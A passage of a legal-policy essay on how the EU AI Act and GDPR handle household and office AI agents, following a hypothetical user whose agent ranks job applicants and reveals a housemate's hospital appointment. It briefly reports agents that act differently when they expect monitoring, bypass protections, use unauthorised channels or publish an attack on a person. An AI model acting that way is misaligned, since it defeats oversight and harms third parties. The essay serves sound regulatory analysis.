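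In Dublin, the company that sells the agent is its provider. Maya uses it for her own household, so she is not a deployer, and the agent has no deployer. Article 2 separately exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from deployer duties.

The gap matters most if the agent is high-risk, meaning it must meet the Act's strictest requirements. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and, for many systems, tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them. Nobody in Maya's home has any of these duties. Their absence is sensible enough when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, since the answer rarely affects anyone else, but Maya's agent also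 affects her housemate, her letting agent and a cleaning firm.

The exception depends on the activity, so an agent that picks its own tasks can take its user outside it. Suppose Maya sells pottery at weekends and uses her personal inbox for customers too. If the agent finds an unpaid invoice and sends the buyer a reminder, that is arguably professional use, and Maya may have become a deployer without changing any settings.

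On a literal reading of the Act, a hobbyist who assembles a household agent could be its provider, because the definition of a provider has no exception for private use and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Act does exempt systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. Even without that exemption, a regulator seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist who only automated their shopping.

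Suppose Maya's employer, a firm with 40 staff, buys the same agent for everyone in the office. The firm is a deployer because its staff use the agent under its authority. If the agent is high-risk, the firm has all the duties that nobody had in Maya's home, even if the instruction is the same. It must also inform the workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at work.

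If an employee connects a private agent to the office calendar without telling anyone, it is hard to describe the use as being under the firm's authority, because the firm never authorised the agent. The employee may well be the deployer, since the activity is not purely personal. Data protection law uses a different test to decide who is a controller or processor, so these conclusions do not carry over to it.

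### Intended purpose and the high-risk class

The Act also fixes the system's intended purpose in advance. This is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The definition doesn't include the user's own purpose.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices. Under Article 6(2), its intended purpose includes one of the uses listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

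- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A provider can avoid high-risk classification under Annex III by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data automatically to evaluate them.

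None of the four things Maya's agent did appears to match a use in Annex III. If the Act classified agents by what they did, hers would not be high-risk.

The high-risk rules do not apply to anyone yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the Commission's page on agents confirms. Some transparency duties have already begun, and *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the dates.

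| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

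### An agent that starts ranking job applicants

Suppose the office manager at Maya's firm has told the new agent to "keep the office running". The firm advertises for a receptionist, and 60 applications arrive in the inbox. Without further instructions, the agent reads and scores them, puts the best five at the top and drafts rejections to the other 55.

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers ranking applicants, since it includes systems intended for recruitment or selection, such as those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret this broadly to include evaluations that don't decide who gets the job but appreciably influence the process, for instance by giving some applications priority. Converting the files to one format would count as preparatory, but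 scoring them would not.

Under the draft, a human making the final choice has no bearing on whether a use falls within Annex III, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. Splitting the work between one agent that reads and another that scores wouldn't avoid it either, because the draft treats linked actions in "agentic AI systems" as a single system when together they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

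The word "intended" causes the difficulty. Providers must classify a system before they place it on the market, so the class depends on the provider's description rather than on what the agent did with the 60 applications. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that, until the draft appeared, nobody knew whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class just by describing its agent as meant for something else.

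Under the draft, the European Commission will treat a multi-purpose system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper interprets this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may be hard to rebut.

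If the firm's agent was sold for any use, it was high-risk from the day of sale, before it had ranked anybody. The same reasoning would apply to Maya's agent at home, even if it only ever paid gas bills. This solves the problem of drift because the agent is already treated as high-risk before its use changes. It also gives every maker of a general personal agent a strong reason to write exclusions into all of its materials before December 2027.

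Suppose this provider clearly excluded recruitment in its instructions, advertising and contracts. The agent is then not high-risk, and by the draft's logic, ranking the applicants does not make it high-risk. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. DLA Piper explains that the regulatory burden falls on whoever determines and directs the high-risk use.

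But nobody at the firm directed this one. If the manager noticed the ranking and invited the top five to interview, a regulator could reasonably treat the firm as having adopted the new purpose. If the agent sent the refusals itself and the manager never looked, it is much harder to say that the firm modified anything. The original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its agent into a high-risk system, so under the amended Article 25 it would not have to help a new provider comply.

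The Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It doesn't close the gap, since an agent that starts scoring applications because it found them in an inbox fits neither description well. In any case, the duty to assess the risks of misuse applies to providers of high-risk systems, and this provider has kept its agent out of that class.

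Nannini and colleagues suggest that the maker of a general-purpose agent platform should either restrict its purpose technically as well as by contract, or design for the strictest class it can foresee. A technical restriction would be better than wording alone because the exclusion would then match what the product does. For example, a provider that excludes recruitment could build its agent so that it won't score job applications.

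The employment category may also cover household tasks that Maya wouldn't expect it to. It covers the selection of self-employed people, and one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is an online platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers. If Maya's agent compared three sole-trader cleaners by their reviews and picked one, it would be doing something similar. A single household has far less influence on a cleaner's livelihood than a platform does, but an agent with a million users might have more. A footnote in the draft makes an exception for systems that evaluate the offer rather than the person, so comparing the cleaners' prices would probably fall outside the category.

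The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

The transparency rules in Article 50 depend much less on intended purpose. A provider whose system interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty applies whether or not an agent is high-risk.

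In July 2026 the Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which deal with agents specifically. As Mishcon de Reya explains, an agent that can interact with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will interact with people, the provider should build in disclosure for every situation where this is reasonably likely. The law firm Gleiss Lutz adds that agents should identify themselves to the person instructing them, at key steps and at each new interaction.

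For agents that choose their own tasks, the guidance works better than the high-risk rules, because the provider only has to recognise a kind of situation, such as writing to a person, and doesn't have to predict the task. When Maya's agent emails the cleaning firm, it should introduce itself as an AI agent acting for Maya. Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

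The first weakness is that Article 50 would probably not require any disclosure if the agent fills in an energy company's web form and no employee reads it, because the agent has then interacted only with a machine. The company would go on believing that Maya had typed the application herself. The second weakness is that the guidelines do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that they will apply only from their formal adoption, which will follow once all the translations are ready. The duties in Article 50 itself have applied since August.

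### Whether oversight means watching every act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it is going wrong
- remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
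- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The article requires that people be able to oversee the system, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. Its wording doesn't require anyone to approve each act. The only exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify each identification before the deployer acts on it. This exception shows that the legislators knew how to require a human check on every decision and chose not to do so for the other uses in Annex III.

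An agent that runs every half hour could in principle comply if a trained employee reviewed its log each day and could switch it off. But the ability to disregard or override an output is only useful before the output takes effect. A manager can review a shortlist on Monday before acting on it, but an applicant who received a refusal on Saturday has already read it. An agent that acts will therefore often need to pause before any step that can't be undone, so that someone can override it.

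Nannini and colleagues propose deciding at run time how much oversight each action needs, based on signals such as the model's confidence and who is affected. The same type of decision might go through automatically in one case and wait for a person's approval in another. They see this as a way to meet Article 14's requirement that oversight match the risk. It could also reduce the number of approval requests, which matters because people who see a stream of prompts approve nearly all of them, according to Anthropic's figures on Claude Code.

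Gardhouse and colleagues are more doubtful, and consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without humans. They also cite research suggesting that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't. If so, the employee who reads the daily log may see only how the agent behaves when it expects monitoring.

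Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to build in a stop button, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone to watch the agent and use the button. Maya uses her agent in a private home and isn't a deployer, so her agent would have the button, but nobody would be obliged to watch the agent or use the button.

### Whether the Act already works for agents

The case that the EU AI Act can handle such agents rests on its neutrality about technology. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it operates in, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects, and they use these factors to sort agents into nine categories. An agent that screens CVs must meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties under the Act, even though both may run on the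 same software. Their entry for personal assistants, which manage email, calendars and travel, lists transparency and data protection rules but no high-risk use.

They conclude that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This seems workable for an agent that processes refunds for one shop. For Maya's agent, the provider could list the email account, the calendar, the card and the browser, but the browser can reach most websites, and the affected people include anyone who writes to her.

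Nannini and colleagues find that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The Act covers such an agent, so from December 2027 the provider could not lawfully sell it for an Annex III use.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic, because the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when somebody deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that distinct people fill distinct roles. They illustrate the problem with the second assumption using an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial, Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who pressed it. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, results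 at Anthropic's offices improved substantially, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The vending machine experiment is decent evidence that test results from one setting may be a poor guide to the next, although a vending machine is not a high-risk system and the people involved enjoyed exploiting it. This is a problem for a law that relies on assessment before sale. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar point about Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is unambiguously correct.

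In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) make the sharpest criticism of fixed purposes, calling reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw". An agent works in a loop, acting, observing the result and acting again, so it generates steps that nobody programmed. From this they infer that all of its intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable to the developer.

That goes too far, because a developer who can't predict the agent's next click can still foresee that an agent with access to an office inbox will come across job applications. Osmond and Jego come close to accepting this when they discuss the UK's data protection regulator, arguing that an agent's purpose cannot become too wide on its own because its instructions and the tools it can reach strictly limit what it does. If so, a developer can foresee at least the range of the agent's actions from the tools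 it gives the agent.

They also argue that the split between provider and deployer collapses when a company takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. But the Act treats models and systems separately. Nannini and colleagues explain that the model's maker has one set of obligations and the provider of the agent built on it has another. A company that builds such an agent and puts it into service under its own name would be the agent's provider, and also its deployer if it used the agent itself.

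The roles fail more clearly where there are too few people to fill them, as in Maya's home, or where no person made the change that would transfer the duties, as with the job applicants. To fix these problems, the Act would need a way to reclassify an agent when it starts doing something different, and it would need to make someone responsible for noticing when that happens. A wider definition of an AI system would fix neither problem.

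### A law that redefined the user

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a self-driving vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while an authorised feature drives. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, explains that this person is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. Responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer.

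If the vehicle issues a "transition demand", the user-in-charge must take back control within the time allowed, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance.

On some journeys the vehicle needs no user-in-charge, so everyone on board may be a passenger, or the vehicle may be empty. The Act provides for a company licensed as an operator to oversee these journeys in place of a person at the wheel and deal with problems that arise.

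The UK and EU Acts take nearly opposite approaches to human attention. Under the UK Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, and the Act reallocates legal duties to reflect this. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight but does not require private users to provide it.

Interface proposes applying the British approach to AI agents, with five levels of autonomy. At the two lowest levels, the agent performs narrow tasks under substantial supervision and the user remains largely responsible. Responsibility begins to shift to developers at levels three and four. At level five, where the agent decides on tasks and carries them out with minimal human involvement, developers and providers bear more of it. Product liability law partly determines who pays for damage, but the same levels could also determine who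 has to supervise the agent.

The analogy has limits, which Interface partly acknowledges when it notes that vehicles have a narrower scope than agents. Driving is one activity, with a highway code and a seat for the person in charge. An official body can test whether a car drives safely, but no comparable test exists for running a household. Maya may be in a meeting or asleep while the agent works on a remote server, so it is unclear when she would be "in a position" to control it.

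The idea still applies reasonably well to Maya's agent. She could count as in charge while the agent can reach her and she can take over. A request for her approval would work like a transition demand. If she didn't answer, the agent would leave the energy contract unsigned, as a car would come to a safe stop. If she stayed silent for weeks, the company that runs the agent would have to supervise it or switch it off. Someone would then have the oversight duties that the EU's Act leaves unassigned in a private home.

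### Agents with no identifiable user

An agent can also be left without a user. Suppose Maya dies and her agent keeps reordering groceries until the card expires. Because she bought the agent from a company, there is still a provider with obligations under the AI Act, and that company can presumably close the account. Until then, the agent would keep telling people it acts for Maya, which would satisfy the wording of the transparency guidelines but mislead everyone it wrote to.

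The user is harder to identify when somebody sets up an open-source agent on a rented server, gives it a broad goal and stops supervising it. That person may have been a deployer at first, but whether they still are depends on what it means to use a system "under its authority". The most sensible reading is that the role lasts as long as the person could stop the agent, since otherwise anyone could escape a deployer's duties by abandoning the system. But this reading doesn't cover someone who can't stop the agent because they have lost the password, and a deployer who used a false name may be impossible to trace.

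Interface describes this as a problem of visibility, a term from research by Alan Chan and colleagues that means knowing when, where, how and by whom agents are being used. When the coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer, the maintainer could see what the agent had written but not who was behind it. The duty to disclose on whose behalf an agent acts would help in such a case only if the person who configured the agent had left the disclosure on and given a real name.

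If no user can be found, a regulator may still be able to act against a provider. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. That works for a commercial agent that depends on its provider's servers, but not for a copy of open-source software that runs on its own. The company that rents out the server could shut that copy down within minutes, and it is the only business that could. But Mishcon de Reya reports that the Commission's transparency guidelines place intermediaries such as hosting services outside the Act, so the company has no duty under it to find out what is running.

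## Consent to the use of personal data

Maya's agent told a cleaning firm when her housemate, Dan, had a medical appointment. Dan never installed the agent, and nobody asked him about it. The AI Act places no deployer's duties on anyone in a private home, so Dan's protection comes mainly from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both cover almost any use an organisation makes of information about an identifiable person, and both require one of six legal grounds for that use, including consent.

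### What Maya agreed to at set-up

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, the person the data is about, must give consent by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent is freely given if she can refuse without suffering for it. It is specific if it relates to a stated purpose, and informed if she knows at least who will use the data and why. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, because the person has taken no action. She may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

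Suppose Maya ticked a box that let the company use her email and calendar "to help run my household". Her agreement was unambiguous because she ticked the box herself, and it was probably freely given if the company also offered a version that couldn't read her inbox. But neither she nor the company knew then that the agent would look for a cleaner, or that it would read Dan's appointments to find a free afternoon, so it is hard to call her agreement to those uses specific or informed.

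The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), published before most of these products existed, warns that it may be hard to establish in advance which data an agentic system will gather and for what purposes, and that the system might find new uses for data as it pursues its goals.

The company can't easily solve this by rewording its request for consent. If it asks for consent to "pay recurring bills", the consent is valid for bills, but the agent exceeds it by booking a cleaner. If it asks for consent to anything useful around the house, the wording covers the cleaner but specifies little. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that organisations could set purposes too broadly in order to cover every potential operation (*Data protection and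 privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents).

Asking users to renew their consent at intervals would help. Firms told the DRCF (2026) that what a user intended and allowed can become unclear as an agent keeps working after the first prompt. They suggested prominent renewal requests and "intent-expiry", under which a permission ends when its task does. Permission to search for a mortgage, for example, would end once the user had secured one. Running a household has no end point, so Maya's permission would need to expire at set intervals instead, perhaps every three months. Each renewal request would list what the agent had begun doing since the last one.

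### New uses for old data

A separate rule, purpose limitation, applies whichever legal ground the company relies on. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, including its relationship with the person
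- the nature of the data, especially if they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

This test allows some change of purpose. If Maya's agent opened a gas bill to pay it and later used the same bill to compare tariffs, the two purposes are closely linked and she would expect the second. If it read her pharmacy receipts to check a refund, inferred that she was pregnant and started pricing prams, nearly every factor would count against the new use. But an organisation that originally relied on consent will usually have to ask again before using the data for a new purpose.

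The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) states in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that a controller reusing data for a new purpose must tell the person about that purpose beforehand. An agent that runs every half hour would therefore have to detect that its purpose had changed and notify the person before continuing. Current agents can send the notice, but it is less clear whether they can reliably tell a new purpose from another step towards the old one, and people would often disagree about this too.

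Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that the purposes for which data is used may drift if one agent draws on the same memory for several activities, and that keeping data "just in case" can breach the GDPR. An office can give its recruitment agent and its travel agent separate memories. In a household, separation would remove much of the product's appeal, which is that it can use information from one activity in another, such as remembering what a friend said about nuts when it books dinner.

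### Legal grounds other than consent

The company may not need Maya's consent for most of what the agent does with her own data, because the GDPR also allows uses that are necessary to perform a contract with the person the data is about. Maya bought a service that looks after her bills, and it can't do that without reading them. This legal basis suits delegation fairly well because it doesn't require a new agreement for each use.

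A company can rely on its contract with a user only when using their data is "necessary" to perform that contract. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the use must be objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract, and doubted that personalised content on a social network met that standard. The judgment doesn't bind UK courts, though they may take account of it. Reading an energy bill to switch tariffs would probably meet the standard. Searching a year of the user's messages to friends for things they might want to buy is closer to personalised content. The company could promise in its contract to do whatever it infers the user wants, but every use of their data would then become necessary, which a court would be unlikely to accept.

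Legitimate interests are another possible ground. The organisation must identify a real interest, show that it needs the data to serve it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the person concerned. It does not need the person's consent, but the person can object.

Neither ground is enough for "special category" data, which include information about health, religion and sexual orientation. The organisation must also meet an extra condition, and for a commercial household agent the realistic one is explicit consent. The ICO points out that an agent may infer such data even when its purpose has nothing to do with them. It wants organisations to assess that possibility, then either find a valid condition and tell people, or restrict the agent technically. The law therefore sets its strictest consent requirements for the inferences that a company is least able to describe when the user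 sets up the agent.

### Whether the company is a controller or a processor

The controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, must find the legal ground for using them. A processor uses the data on the controller's behalf and, under Article 28, only on documented instructions. If a processor starts to determine the purposes and means itself, it counts as a controller for that use, as a payroll firm would if it sold employees' addresses to advertisers.

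Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* reports that, under the Spanish guide, a service that processes data to provide an agent's functions will typically be a processor. The guide covers organisations but not household use, and the GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". If Maya is exempt and the company is merely her processor, nobody has to identify a legal ground or answer an objection from Dan. The GDPR's introductory text partly prevents this by stating that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities, but it doesn't settle whether the company is a controller or a processor.

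The argument for calling the company a processor is that Maya's instruction is in writing, the agent works only for her, and the company gains nothing from telling a cleaner about Dan. Similarly, a firm that stores family photographs holds a lot of data about other people without deciding how anyone uses it.

But her sentence states a goal, not an instruction to use particular data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says that only the controller may decide certain "essential means", including which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who will receive them. The processor may choose technical details such as the software. In Dan's case the agent, not Maya, selected the calendar entry, the person and the recipient.

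The ICO says that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", and that organisations that can't fully control an agent's behaviour still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. On that view, a company that designs and runs a system to find its own purposes for using personal data has determined those purposes, at least in general terms, even if its staff didn't select them.

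A company seems better treated as a controller when its agent infers the user's goals. That would be too harsh for a per-task instruction such as "send this file to Anna", where the company simply carries out the user's choice. The same company could therefore switch between processor and controller within half an hour, depending on how much the agent had to infer. This is awkward to administer, and a company with a very proactive agent might do better to accept a controller's duties throughout. Until regulators publish their guidance on agents, this argument rests on general principles.

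### Dan's appointment

Suppose Maya and Dan share a calendar with the entry "Dan hospital, Thursday 2pm". The agent tells the cleaning firm in writing that Dan has a hospital appointment, so the flat will be empty from two until four.

The household exemption probably covers Maya. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public website. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused the exemption to a homeowner whose security camera filmed the street. One message to one cleaning firm is quite different from both cases. If the agent had asked for cleaners on a public neighbourhood forum and mentioned the hospital there, Maya might have lost the exemption without knowing about the post.

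The company, if it is a controller, is in a weaker position. Dan didn't consent, and Maya can't consent for him just because they share a flat. He also has no contract with the company, which leaves legitimate interests as the possible legal basis. Getting a flat cleaned is a legitimate interest, but the cleaning firm only needed to know that the flat would be empty between two and four. It didn't need the word "hospital", so the disclosure fails the necessity test.

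The agent's mention of a hospital appointment may also be health data. In *Lindqvist*, the court treated a remark that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds as information about her health. If the appointment also counts as health data, the company needs one of the extra conditions for special category data. None of them seems to fit, so the message was probably unlawful. If the agent had sent only the hours, the company could have defended the message fairly easily.

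A controller that obtains personal data from someone other than the data subject must normally inform the data subject within a month, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The ICO calls the failure to do so "invisible processing", because people who don't know that an organisation has their data can't exercise their rights. An agent with a million users would hold personal data about nearly everyone who writes to them. Its maker would surely argue that informing all these people would take disproportionate effort. A regulator might well accept that argument for a name in an email header, but should be slower to accept it for details of medical appointments.

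Engineers could have prevented the disclosure. *From Rights to Runtime* proposes a gate that checks whether the data an agent sends out fit the purpose of sending them. It would have let the hours through and held back the reason. The AEPD recommends a cruder minimum, which security specialists call the Rule of 2. Without supervision, an agent should not be able to do all three of these things: process unvetted input, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The AEPD's example of a forbidden combination is an agent that answers email by itself. Maya's agent can do all three, so the rule would have required it to show her the message first, though she might have approved it without reading it.

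### Decisions that no person reviews

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The AEPD repeats the established guidance that a decision is significant enough if it could seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or exclude or discriminate against them.

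The office agent that sent refusals to job applicants would meet that test, but telling a cleaner about Dan's afternoon would not. The AEPD notes that an agent can still harm confidentiality by sending information by email. The agency wants designers to make some of an agent's actions reversible, but a disclosure cannot be undone once the cleaning firm has read it.

The 12-month energy contract had legal effects on Maya, and no human decided on it. If the company behind the agent is a controller, Article 22 might apply even though the agent acted for her benefit and on her instruction. Legislators plainly had in mind banks and employers that decide about people, so a court might hold that a person's own agent isn't deciding about her, though that argument is weaker when the agent had to infer nearly everything.

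Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of the UK's restrictions on automated decisions. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow most significant automated decisions on any ordinary legal ground, with tighter limits if the decision relies on special category data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards might come too late for Maya, because she could contest the decision with the agent's maker but the energy company would still have a contract.

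In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that, among other things, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The proposal was a companion to the regulation that has since postponed parts of the AI Act. According to the EDPS's *Newsletter 86*, the EDPS and two German regulators arranged a public debate on the proposals for 8 June 2026, so they were not yet law by then.

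### What the UK regulator opened in 2026

The ICO has done more on agents this year than most of its counterparts. On 8 October it announced that ten developers, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or committed to doing so. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

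On the same day the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a non-binding 37-page document in which the ICO sets out how it currently reads the law and asks companies how they cope with it. In a second article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), Rijo counts 30 requests for evidence under six themes. Transparency has eight, while the theme covering fairness and purpose limitation has three, the fewest of any. One of the three is for real examples of how organisations have assessed whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Another request, under accountability, is for views on what developers should tell deployers so that they can work out who is controller and who is processor.

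The count is at best a rough guide to priorities. Still, those two questions are the most important ones to answer for agents with inferred goals, and the ICO evidently doesn't think it has answered them yet.

The answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO would take into account when it enforces the law. The code depends on secondary legislation. Early in the year, Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* found that the timing was still unclear. In May the ICO (2026) also promised dedicated guidance on agents as part of its work for 2026/27.

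*AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's most recent publication and a November report on online advertising, finds that agents create no new data protection requirements, though organisations may have to apply the existing ones differently. An organisation can't transfer its responsibility to an agent that runs its campaigns, and automation should help it to pass on people's choices, including a withdrawal of consent. For a personal agent, that would mean that if Maya withdrew the agent's permission to use her calendar, it should stop reading the calendar and tell any service it had shared the data with.

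### Whether people's approvals mean much

One remedy for vague consent at set-up is to ask for consent when the agent is about to use personal data. But Claude Code users approved nearly all the permission prompts they saw, so an approval may be weak evidence of what a person wants.

Research on smartphones produced similar evidence much earlier. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Phones now show the request when an app first needs the data, but the user is still deciding based on the first use, and later uses may be very different.

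Researchers have therefore tried to predict what users would say. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues followed 131 people in daily life and trained a program on their past decisions and behaviour. It predicted their privacy decisions correctly 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as phones that asked only once. The program was meant to grant or refuse access when its confidence was high and otherwise ask the user.

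Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They found that people's decisions depended on the context but were fairly consistent within a given context. Their model predicted these decisions correctly 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any of the user's past decisions, and adding just one to four of them improved it noticeably.

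Accuracy can be misleading here, because a program that approved everything would have predicted nearly all of the Claude Code users' answers but none of their refusals. Answers in the 2025 study must have varied more, since a model without the participants' history scored only 66.9%. Even so, the useful measure for a household agent is how many refusals a model correctly predicts. If Maya's agent made 200 decisions about her data in six months, an accuracy of 85.1% would still mean about 30 mistakes, and the decision about the hospital could be one of them.

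### Whether a correct prediction of consent is consent

Under the GDPR, an AI model's prediction that a person would agree to the use of their data is not consent, even if the prediction is always correct. The GDPR requires the person to indicate their wishes through a statement or an affirmative action, and a prediction is neither. *Planet49* supports this reading, because the court held that a pre-ticked box did not give valid consent, although many people who left it ticked may have been happy to agree.

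A reasonable objection is that the law accepts a tap on a consent prompt from someone who hasn't read it, but rejects a careful inference from a hundred choices she did think about. If consent is meant to ensure that organisations use data as people wish, the inference may serve that aim better.

But consent also gives a person the chance to decide differently this time. Maya might refuse something she has always allowed because she is in a bad mood, has read a news story, or no longer trusts the company. A model can learn from that refusal only after she has had the chance to make it. Asking her also lets her know that something is about to happen, and she can't withdraw consent if she doesn't know that anyone has attributed it to her. Doctors and relatives sometimes decide by asking what a patient would have wanted, but they do so when the patient can't answer, whereas Maya can answer by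 phone.

A user could agree at set-up that a model may predict whether she would consent to a use of her data and answer on her behalf. That would be a real choice, but she would be agreeing to an open-ended set of uses that nobody could describe to her. Such consent is easier to defend for a narrow class of uses, such as sharing her address with delivery firms, than for her whole inbox.

Under agency law, a human agent's sound inference from what Maya has said or done can bind her to a contract, but it can't supply her consent to the use of her data. An agent might therefore have authority to hire the cleaner but lack valid consent to use the information it relied on, in which case that use would need another legal ground.

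Predictions of whether a user would consent could still be useful without replacing consent. They can help a company judge what its users reasonably expect, which matters when it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. An agent can also use them to decide when to interrupt the user. It can block an action at once if the user is predicted to refuse, because leaving data alone requires no consent, and ask when the prediction is uncertain. Users might also read more of the prompts if there are fewer of them.

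None of this helps Dan, because a model trained on Maya's choices predicts what Maya would allow, and she may be far more relaxed about his hospital appointments than he is. Wu and colleagues found that people's preferences tend to resemble those of others, so a company might try to estimate Dan's answer from other people's, but that would be a guess about people in general. The agent would have to ask Dan what he wants or leave the hospital out of the message.

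## Consent to payments and purchases

In payment law, who bears a loss usually depends on whether the payer consented. The bank must generally refund a payment the payer did not authorise, but it can refuse to refund an authorised one, so any remedy then has to come from the seller or someone else.

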